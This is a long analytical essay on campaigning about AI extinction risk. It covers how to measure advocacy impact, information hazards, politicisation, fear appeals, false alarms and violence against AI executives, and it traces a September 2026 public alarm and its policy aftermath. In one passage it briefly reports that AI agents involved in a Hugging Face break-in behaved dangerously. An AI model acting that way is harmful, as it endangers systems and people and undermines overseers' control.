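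A newspaper's readership overstates the audience for any one article, because most people who open a newspaper skip most of it. The Observatory's first two Dutch articles appeared in newspapers with a claimed readership of 1.2 million, but that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. An editor may be able to provide a much better starting point: how many people opened the online version and how long they stayed.

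### Matching the channel to the goal

A channel that changes minds cheaply can still be an expensive way to reach another goal, such as getting lawmakers to sign a statement. About 2% of the people on ControlAI's mailing list act when it asks them to. If changing a reader's view cost $10, and 2% of those readers then emailed a lawmaker, each email would cost $500. At one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails, as in Britain, each signature would cost at least $500,000. ControlAI's British team used about four staff-years to get 125 signatures, which works out to about $4,800 each even at $150,000 per staff-year, an invented but generous figure.

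Briefings suit an organisation that wants a particular law, and it should bring a draft to the meeting. Newspaper articles are the cheapest way for a small group to introduce the argument to many people. Long videos and books hold people's attention for hours and seem better at recruiting researchers. An open letter is worth organising if the organisation already knows people whose signatures will make news and has a campaign ready for the following week. Protest can show politicians that some voters care enough to turn out, though a small turnout, such as 300 people in a city of nine million, may suggest that few voters care.

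Polls show the most room for improvement in how highly voters rank AI among other issues, but none of these channels can cheaply make it a top issue. Doing that probably takes years of repetition or a major event, and a group with three employees can do little more than have a good article ready when the event comes.

A small organisation can't afford to wait for a national survey to find out that its channel is failing. It should write down the success rate it expects at the earliest step and work out how long a run of failures would be too unlikely to put down to bad luck. If it expects editors to accept one article in five, the chance of 14 rejections in a row is

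$$0.8^{14} \approx 0.04$$

so after 14 it should change the article or the channel. If it expects half of its briefings to win a supporter, five failures in a row have a chance of only 3%.

Later steps need their own checks, because the first number can be high even when nothing follows from it. By Trazzi's rule of thumb, a video with 20,000 views and 50 likes probably got most of its views through paid advertising. For briefings, Miotti and colleagues also count how many lawmakers later speak or write publicly about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. They had reached 21 such statements in Britain, far fewer than the signatures, but lawmakers are much less likely to make a public statement just to be polite. A newspaper article has succeeded if a journalist with no connection to the organisation takes up the subject, as a leading Dutch columnist did in 2022. If a year of articles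 produces no such follow-up, no invitations and no calls from officials, the organisation should try something else, however many readers the newspapers claim.

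## Avoiding harm from the warnings themselves

Warnings about extinction can do harm even if they are true. In its founding post, the Existential Risk Observatory listed the side effects that people feared from careless publicity: panic, depression, passiveness, politicisation and the crowding out of other important topics. The founders had looked at social media reactions to earlier articles about existential risk and had not seen these effects to any significant extent. They concluded that more such articles should not have large side effects.

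This was fair evidence that an article in *The Guardian* doesn't start a panic. It was weaker evidence about depression and polarization, because a depressed reader may post nothing and a subject takes years to become partisan. The list also left out violence, and the possibility that warnings would encourage people to build the technology. Five years later there has been no mass panic, and the University of Zurich experiments found little sign that such warnings crowd out people's other worries. But concern about AI has become more partisan, and a man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive had written about human extinction, so the Observatory would have to qualify its claim today.

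### Information hazards

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several kinds. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a *data hazard*, because someone could use it to make the virus. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. For example, a capable physicist who hears that splitting atoms could power a bomb can work out much of the rest. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from, and experts who keep worrying about one of them make the choice easier.

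Warnings have drawn a terrorist group's attention to a dangerous weapon at least once. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his allies had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. Al-Qaeda then set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, though it never produced a working weapon.

As a precaution, the Observatory in 2021 asked people at leading existential-risk organisations for advice, followed the content and style of what those organisations had already published, and promised to leave out technical details and "rather point to a weakness in the system that should be fixed".

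These precautions work better against data hazards than against attention hazards. Bostrom warns that an idea can still do harm after it is public, so relying on published work does not guarantee safety. Pointing to a weakness that nobody has fixed also helps anyone who wants to exploit it.

The main argument about misalignment carries little of this risk, because hardly anyone wants to lose control of their own AI system. Articles about misuse need more care. Writers can explain that AI might help someone make a biological weapon without revealing which germ to choose or which step is easiest. A biosecurity specialist should check such an article before it goes to an editor, since the organisation would probably never find out that it had helped an attacker.

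If someone publishes a dangerous detail, correcting it quietly is better than publicly demanding its removal. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Warnings as advertising

Anyone who says a technology could end the world also implies that it is very powerful. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb programme, while Germany never came close to having a weapon.

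Warnings about AI seem to have had a similar effect. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, a critic, but OpenAI's founders did give the dangers of AI as one reason for starting it.

Governments can draw the same conclusion as investors. *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, a Hindustan Times report on a November 2026 conference in Vienna, describes such predictions as sometimes being a "perverse advertisement" for a new technology. Repeated warnings that AI could outwit humans and cripple infrastructure have convinced people that it would give the countries that build it an overwhelming strategic advantage.

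Investors and governments already know that AI is powerful, so one more newspaper article will hardly add to this effect now. It was probably largest when few people had heard the argument. A writer can still reduce it by explaining that, unlike an atomic bomb, an uncontrollable superintelligence would give its builder no advantage, because the builder couldn't control it either. If officials start citing an organisation's warnings as a reason to build faster, the organisation has failed to get this point across.

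In Prospect, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. In his view, technology companies have exploited old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, which makes the danger proof of their genius. If the public also believes that technical progress is inevitable, he thinks, it has no reason to think it could refuse the technology. Ball says the real counter-argument is about this framing, not the probabilities.

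Yet many of the people who warn have nothing to gain from AI sales, including several whom Ball mentions. Stephen Hawking was a physicist. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence, which would be an odd way to advertise it. (They do have other interests, since their institute raises money to spread the warning.)

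The best test of AI company heads' warnings is what they ask for. They signed the 2023 statement, which contained no specific request, but not the 2025 call for a ban, which would have restricted their business. These interests are a good reason to rely on other evidence of the risk, though they don't show that the risk is imaginary.

Ball is more convincing about journalists. When Hinton defended an estimate above 10% on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked how anyone arrives at such a number. An organisation that supplies speakers can help by sending the interviewer the strongest objections beforehand and saying who funds it.

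### Politicisation

If voters come to see extinction risk as one party's cause, politicians in the other party will have a reason to oppose any law about it. YouGov's polls already show a 17-point gap between American liberals and conservatives in concern about AI ending humanity. The gap has opened since 2023 because liberals became more worried while conservatives' views hardly changed.

Conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023, even though President Trump has threatened to challenge state AI laws and his adviser David Sacks accuses Anthropic of spreading fear. This suggests that conservative voters don't simply follow their leaders on AI. Hostility from the White House probably matters more to Republican politicians than to voters, because the politicians would have to defy the president to vote for a strict law. The hostility may also have made liberals more worried, but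 the polls can't show why their views changed.

Some commentators already treat the subject as partisan. The Dossier's opinion piece *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* calls the Future of Life Institute "leftist billionaire funded" and blames the movement's ideas for the attack on Altman's home. A single article can't establish how common this view is, but it shows how a critic can turn a claim about technology into a claim about political enemies.

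An organisation can watch for partisan division by asking the same question in every survey and comparing the answers by party, and by checking whether bills still have sponsors from both parties, as Hawley and Blumenthal's do. Inviting speakers from both parties should help, and so should asking for specific measures, which conservatives in the Engagious focus groups preferred to "more regulation".

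Working with groups that fight discrimination is a good way for people who warn about extinction to answer the charge that they distract from such harms, but it can make extinction risk look like a left-wing cause. A joint statement limited to a measure that both groups want, such as incident reporting, would be less likely to have this effect than a general alliance.

### Fear and fatalism

A frightening article might move readers to act, or it might convince them that nothing can be done. For an Oxford master's dissertation, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. One article was frightening, one described hopeful efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

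The frightening article raised people's ratings of the danger the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect. It increased support for a six-month pause the most. The hopeful article increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI at least as much as the frightening one did, apparently because its readers had more faith that regulation would work.

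The study used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the texts could explain some of these results. The student also admits testing too many things without robust hypotheses. But the finding about regulation fits what psychologists know about fear in other fields. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health. Such messages had a modest positive effect on average, and a larger one if they also told people what they could do about the threat. The researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired.

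Unlike smokers, who can lower their own risk by quitting, readers can do little on their own about superintelligence. This makes fatalism more likely, and after the film *The Day After*, people did have less faith that their own actions would help prevent nuclear war.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes a stronger claim, based on terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from thoughts of their own death by clinging to their existing worldview. A message such as "everyone dies" would therefore catch people's attention, but most of them would then dismiss it.

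The theory has a poor replication record. In one of its classic experiments, writing about their own death strengthened Americans' preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment with about 2,200 people, they found no effect. Defenders replied that several laboratories had tested fewer people than planned, and that the effect appeared in some analyses that excluded those laboratories. This evidence is too weak to support a confident claim that most of the public will reject warnings about extinction.

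Results on AI also count against the idea that frightening warnings make people reject the message. In an Oxford experiment, a frightening article made more people accept the danger. About a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction but don't rank AI among their top two issues. Those voters have not rejected the message. They may think nothing can be done, or they may only half believe the warning.

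A survey can help separate these explanations by asking people whether governments could do anything to lower the risk. If a draft makes readers more worried but less likely to answer yes, it should explain more clearly what governments could do. Organisations should also ask some readers a week later whether the article has disturbed their sleep, since depression was on the Observatory's list and won't show up in a test of beliefs.

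### False alarms

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues predicted in *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their formula was approximately

$$\text{population} = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - \text{year})^{0.99}}$$

Von Foerster's formula for world population worked well for decades. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, close to the real figure of 5.3 billion. But for 2020 it gives 27 billion, when the real figure was 7.8 billion. Von Foerster was not entirely serious, since he chose the doomsday date partly because it was his birthday, but his formula shows that a trend can hold for 30 years and then stop.

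False alarms can endanger people. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because people had stopped taking shelter.

People who predict extinction have a special problem, because nobody will be left to admit that they were right. Every deadline that anyone lives to see will look like a false alarm. How much credibility a warning should lose depends on how confident it was. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the risk over the next ten years is 10%, as a campaigner says, or 0.1%, as a sceptic says. If the ten years pass safely, the probability that the campaigner was right falls only slightly:

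$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 0.47$$

If the campaigner had said 90%, it would fall to about 9%. Real readers are less careful. Jacob Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. In January 2031, many people will remember the date but not the word "could".

A warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm too. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer led governments to cut pollution, and models of COVID-19 deaths helped bring about lockdowns that kept the worst forecasts from coming true. Organisations that give a date in a forecast should therefore also state its probability and the conditions it depends on, and say in advance what would make them lower their estimate. When the date passes, they should discuss the result before their critics do.

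### Violence

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texas man of the attack and say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026).

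The man had also written about "our impending extinction", as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a data centre that residents opposed over pollution and its use of water and electricity, so there is no sign that fear of extinction played a part.

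In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, McCabe (2026) examines both attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), the study found a potential for terrorism but no coordinated campaign, and opposition to AI remains mostly peaceful.

Threats are more common than attacks. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier, a cult-like group called the Zizians, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity, was linked to six deaths. None of the dead ran an AI company, so it is unclear how much that belief contributed to the killings.

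Critics blame warnings of extinction for violence against tech leaders. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt says in The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* that such talk radicalised the man accused of attacking Altman's home. Abrams (2026) writes in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that this could happen because people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply, a pattern also found in the Islamic State.

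If the allegations are true, the warnings probably influenced whom the accused man chose to blame. It is much less clear whether he would have been violent without them, given what his lawyer says about his mental health. About a third of American adults, some 90 million people, see a serious risk of extinction from AI, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. But a message that reaches that many people will also reach some who are very ill or looking for an enemy.

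Fear of extinction is only one of several motives for anti-technology extremism. *Beyond Misuse* uses a scheme by the extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano that distinguishes between fear for humanity's survival, anger over lost work, and a sense that technology deprives life of meaning. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that enthusiasts who describe AI as inevitable and disruptive can also make people desperate. Campaigners who say that nobody can stop the companies may have the same effect.

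There is no reason to think that violence would lower the risk of human extinction. Killing one executive would leave the other companies and governments racing to build AI, and would discredit the people whose support a treaty needs. The Dossier's opinion piece asks why people who expect extinction would stop at writing articles, since a larger harm seems to justify a more extreme response. But even someone who judges acts only by their results would need a reason to expect violence to reduce the harm, and most people would say that murder is wrong whatever its results.

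Before the attack, the accused man asked on the chat server of Stop AI, a protest group, whether he could discuss violence there. The moderators told him that would get him banned, and he never came back. He had also posted on PauseAI's server, although he was never a member, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*. The moderators' answer was right, but it did not stop the attack, so an organisation also needs to decide who reads worrying messages and when that person calls the police. Its articles should criticise decisions rather than call named executives murderers, and they should always suggest a peaceful action with a real chance of working.

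## Judging what the alarm of September 2026 changed

In the second week of September 2026, the claim that AI could kill everyone went from a specialist worry to a subject for late-night television and church Bible study. Campaign groups had wanted this for years, but the dates fall well short of showing that they caused it, or that the alarm caused every AI policy that politicians and companies announced that autumn.

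### From the July letter to the December deadlines

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It asked governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one, a distinction the blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dario Amodei signed it. Sam Altman didn't, but he said in an interview published that day that the industry might have to slow down so that society could adapt (ARY News, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026).

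On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Five days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. His reply had 40 million views by 10 September, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

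Two days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for three steps to slow progress. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him.

On 11 September President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, only about losing the AI race, and he was soon calling such fears a hoax, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts. On 22 September he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Yet a week later he signed an accord on safety controls with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI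 and xAI.

On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five companies to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Amodei published principles for a law the same month. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies in the accord would form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported.

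### What is binding

None of this was binding federal law by early December.

| Measure | Kind | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Not passed |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Auditors due by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Voluntary commitment | Evaluators have started work |
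| Amodei's principles for a law | Proposal | Not law |
| OpenAI's limits on AI ability | Proposal | No agreed limits |
| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | Court case | Undecided |

The bill is by far the strictest of these. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Staff at several AI companies endorsed it. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It lapses when that Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

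Under the accord, each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. The standards due in January may close part of that gap.

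Amodei has gone furthest in carrying out his commitment. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. Altman had promised to match this, and OpenAI now has what Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

The same November essay shows why a statement and a bill need separate entries. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks for compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and he opposes a broad override of state laws. But Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could halt a training run only by persuading a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing milder would work, and the order would expire after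 45 days. The draft would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

Those state requirements are the main binding American rules on frontier models. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed a third law in July 2026, so the September alarm caused none of them. If Congress passed Anthropic's draft as Wiblin describes it, the alarm might then have helped weaken the law.

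### Why this resignation spread

People had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, lists Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023; Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Steve Adler, who left OpenAI; and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026. Hinton is one of the most famous scientists in the field, while Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for a few months. So the standing of the person who resigned can't be the main explanation.

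Hubinger's standing may matter more. He still worked at Anthropic, led the research meant to prevent the disaster, and gave a numerical estimate of the risk. His reply also drew more views than the post he was answering, which had 24 million. The platform's hourly figures could show whether interest rose sharply before or after he replied.

The break-in at Hugging Face is another possible cause, though it had been public for seven weeks and the press coverage in July had not set off a comparable alarm. It seems to have influenced mainly insiders. More than 100 organisations signed a letter on cyberdefence in August, and Coxon told *Wired* that such incidents helped spur him to speak out (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). Sharma left the same company as Coxon in the same year, but before the break-in, and his warning spread much less widely.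 The break-in may explain the difference, but Sharma and Coxon also chose different words, and AI had improved in between.

The third explanation is that improvement. Shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This may have made powerful AI easier to believe in for people who had shrugged off earlier warnings. The Riemann proof in November, which was at least as famous, provides a fairly simple test. Wikipedia publishes daily page views, and views of its article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold in the September week, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. If mathematical breakthroughs cause alarm, views should have jumped again after 20 November.

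Some allies of the president and the AI industry suspect that non-profit campaign groups planned the episode with Coxon. He says that he consulted others who had left AI companies but made the decision himself. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Journal* and suspects that he asked advocacy groups to spread his posts. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination and considers it normal.

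Coordination alone can't explain the alarm, because campaigners had tried it before. Yudkowsky and Soares's book had a large publicity campaign in 2025, yet Soares says the message "never broke containment until now". The director of *The AI Doc* had expected his film to get a bigger reaction in March. The groups did supply a ready-made explanation, people for journalists to interview and a book for worried readers to buy. A researcher could find out how much that mattered by asking reporters whom they phoned that week and how they had heard of those people.

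Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the events of 2026 had dried out. This explanation fits the evidence better than any single cause, although luck probably played a part too, since nobody can reliably predict which post will go viral. It also makes credit hard to divide, because if the alarm required both the warning and those events, either could be credited with all of it.

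### What would have happened anyway

The alarm did not produce the Sanders bill, although *Noahpinion* lists the bill among the reactions to Coxon. Sanders and Casar had already announced it on 3 September, and Sanders' office justified it by citing the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The alarm may have won support and press coverage for the bill before its formal launch on 23 September.

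It is harder to tell whether the alarm prompted Amodei's essay, which came four days after the resignation. Anthropic had already called for a slowdown or a pause in June, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) notes, and Amodei had signed the July letter. The two reasons he gives are that AI is speeding up AI research and that the Hugging Face agents behaved dangerously, but a chief executive whose former employee is all over the news has good reason to respond without saying so. An August draft of the essay would settle the matter, but outsiders can't see one. The most plausible guess is that the alarm led Amodei to publish the essay sooner and pushed rival companies to answer it publicly.

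Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, think that the company heads' calls for a slowdown in turn drew still more attention to the risk. Counting the attention and the calls as separate effects of the resignation therefore partly counts the same thing twice.

Before the accord, Trump had already set up a voluntary scheme in June for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Another voluntary agreement was therefore quite likely at some point. Public pressure may explain why the accord came so soon. The president is less likely to have signed because he had come to fear extinction, given what he had told the United Nations a week earlier.

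Forecasts can put a rough number on such guesses. Suppose forecasters gave a strong federal law on frontier AI a 10% chance of passing by the end of 2027 on 7 September, and an 18% chance on 30 September. The alarm would then account for up to eight percentage points. It might account for less, because other events in those weeks could also have raised the forecast. For example, Anthropic announced on 10 September that it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

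### Concern and action

SmarterArticles argues that most Americans now say AI may destroy humanity and that "nothing happened" as a result. Its evidence includes the London march of about 300 people in February and a March Gallup list of national worries without AI on it, but both came too early to show how people reacted to the alarm in September. Some of the concern was also not new. In October 2025, 53% of Americans had already told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

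Some people did act in September. Soares's publisher told him the book had sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually sold in a week. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit funded mainly by grants, received several donations from individuals, one of them for $40,000. These were quick, private responses, and a week of them is weak evidence of what people will do over a year.

The larger sums came from inside the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation. In November Coxon promised the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, after an outcry over his plan to keep them. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to a reporter outside its headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. Investors had just valued the company at $1.5 trillion,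 according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), so they did not expect the warnings to stop it.

The November elections are easy to misread. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results for the two main AI funding groups:

| Group | Aim | Spent | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 (59%) |
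| Leading the Future | Lighter regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |

The side favoring lighter regulation had a much higher success rate, partly because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Some of the winners it backed support AI rules anyway. Comparing close races would be fairer.

Polls of voters don't isolate the alarm's effect either. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people said this of corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement. Voters backed restrictions on data centres or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 local and state votes with complete counts. But campaigns against data centres have mostly been about noise, pollution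 and electricity bills, and they were well under way before September.

People also went on using chatbots. By early 2026 about half of American adults had tried one, nearly 50% more than in 2024, but that figure also predates the alarm. Continued use is poor evidence that someone doesn't believe the warning, because one person giving up chatbots won't stop a company from building superintelligence. Writing to a member of Congress is a better test of belief, because a legislator could do something about the risk.

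### How much credit a campaign group can claim

One way to measure the contribution of the groundwork is to ask how much less likely the alarm would have been without it:

$$\text{share of credit} = \frac{P(\text{alarm with groundwork}) - P(\text{alarm without it})}{P(\text{alarm with groundwork})}$$

Suppose that an alarm this large had a 30% chance of happening in 2026, and would have had a 20% chance if no group had ever campaigned on extinction. The campaigning then gets a third of the credit, and a group that did 3% of the campaigning could claim about 1% of the credit. If the chance without any campaigning was 29%, the group's share falls to about 0.1%.

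These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the formula shows why a donor shouldn't add up claims of credit from different sources. If the chance would have been only 5% without the Hugging Face break-in, the break-in gets 83% of the credit. Adding the groundwork's third brings the total to more than 100%. Both figures can be right, because the effect of each cause depended on the other.

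A small organisation such as the Existential Risk Observatory will do better with claims it can document, such as a journalist saying that an old opinion piece led them to call, or a member of parliament using a briefing in a speech. It should log these contacts, and any refusals, with dates as they happen, because after a success people tend to overestimate how much they helped. If it claims credit for a share of the public's concern, it also has to accept responsibility for the same share of any backlash, including the president's talk of a hoax.

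### A procedure for judging impact

Anyone can find a success after the event by looking through enough numbers. The Wikipedia views, the book sales and the polls all rose, and a campaigner can quote whichever rose most. The remedy is to choose the measure before seeing the result, write down what would have happened otherwise, and say what would count as failure. It isn't too late to do this for the longer-term effects of the September alarm. An organisation could commit itself now to something like this:

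| Claim about the alarm | Measure | Expected without it | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people connect AI with extinction | Share of Americans who name AI unprompted, March 2027 | About 28% | Under 35% |
| More people protest | Largest AI march in London by the end of March 2027 | About 1,100 people | Under 2,200 |
| Companies accept real restraint | Releases that a company delays or changes because of an outside auditor, by June 2027 | None | None |

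The first two expected figures simply continue earlier trends: the nine-point rise in the Observatory's figure over about two years, and the doubling of PauseAI UK's protests every seven months. From the 300 marchers of February 2026, that doubling gives

$$300 \times 2^{13/7} \approx 1{,}090$$

by the end of March 2027. A march of 1,000 would be the group's biggest ever and still no evidence that the alarm had made any difference.

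The thresholds are judgement calls. In a survey of 300 people, a result of 30% could easily be due to chance, so the threshold for awareness is well above the trend. Requiring double the expected turnout is a cruder rule, and a rainy Saturday could change the result.

The third measure should count only delays caused by an auditor, because other delays have happened without any accord. The US government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026, then reversed the orders, and OpenAI paused its own testing after the break-in. Hiring six auditors by 31 December would meet the White House deadline but would not by itself raise this measure above zero.

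Someone outside the organisation should then score the results, and the organisation should publish them even if all three fail. It should add at least one measure of harm, such as the gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about extinction, because an alarm could pass every test in the table and still make a law harder to get through Congress.
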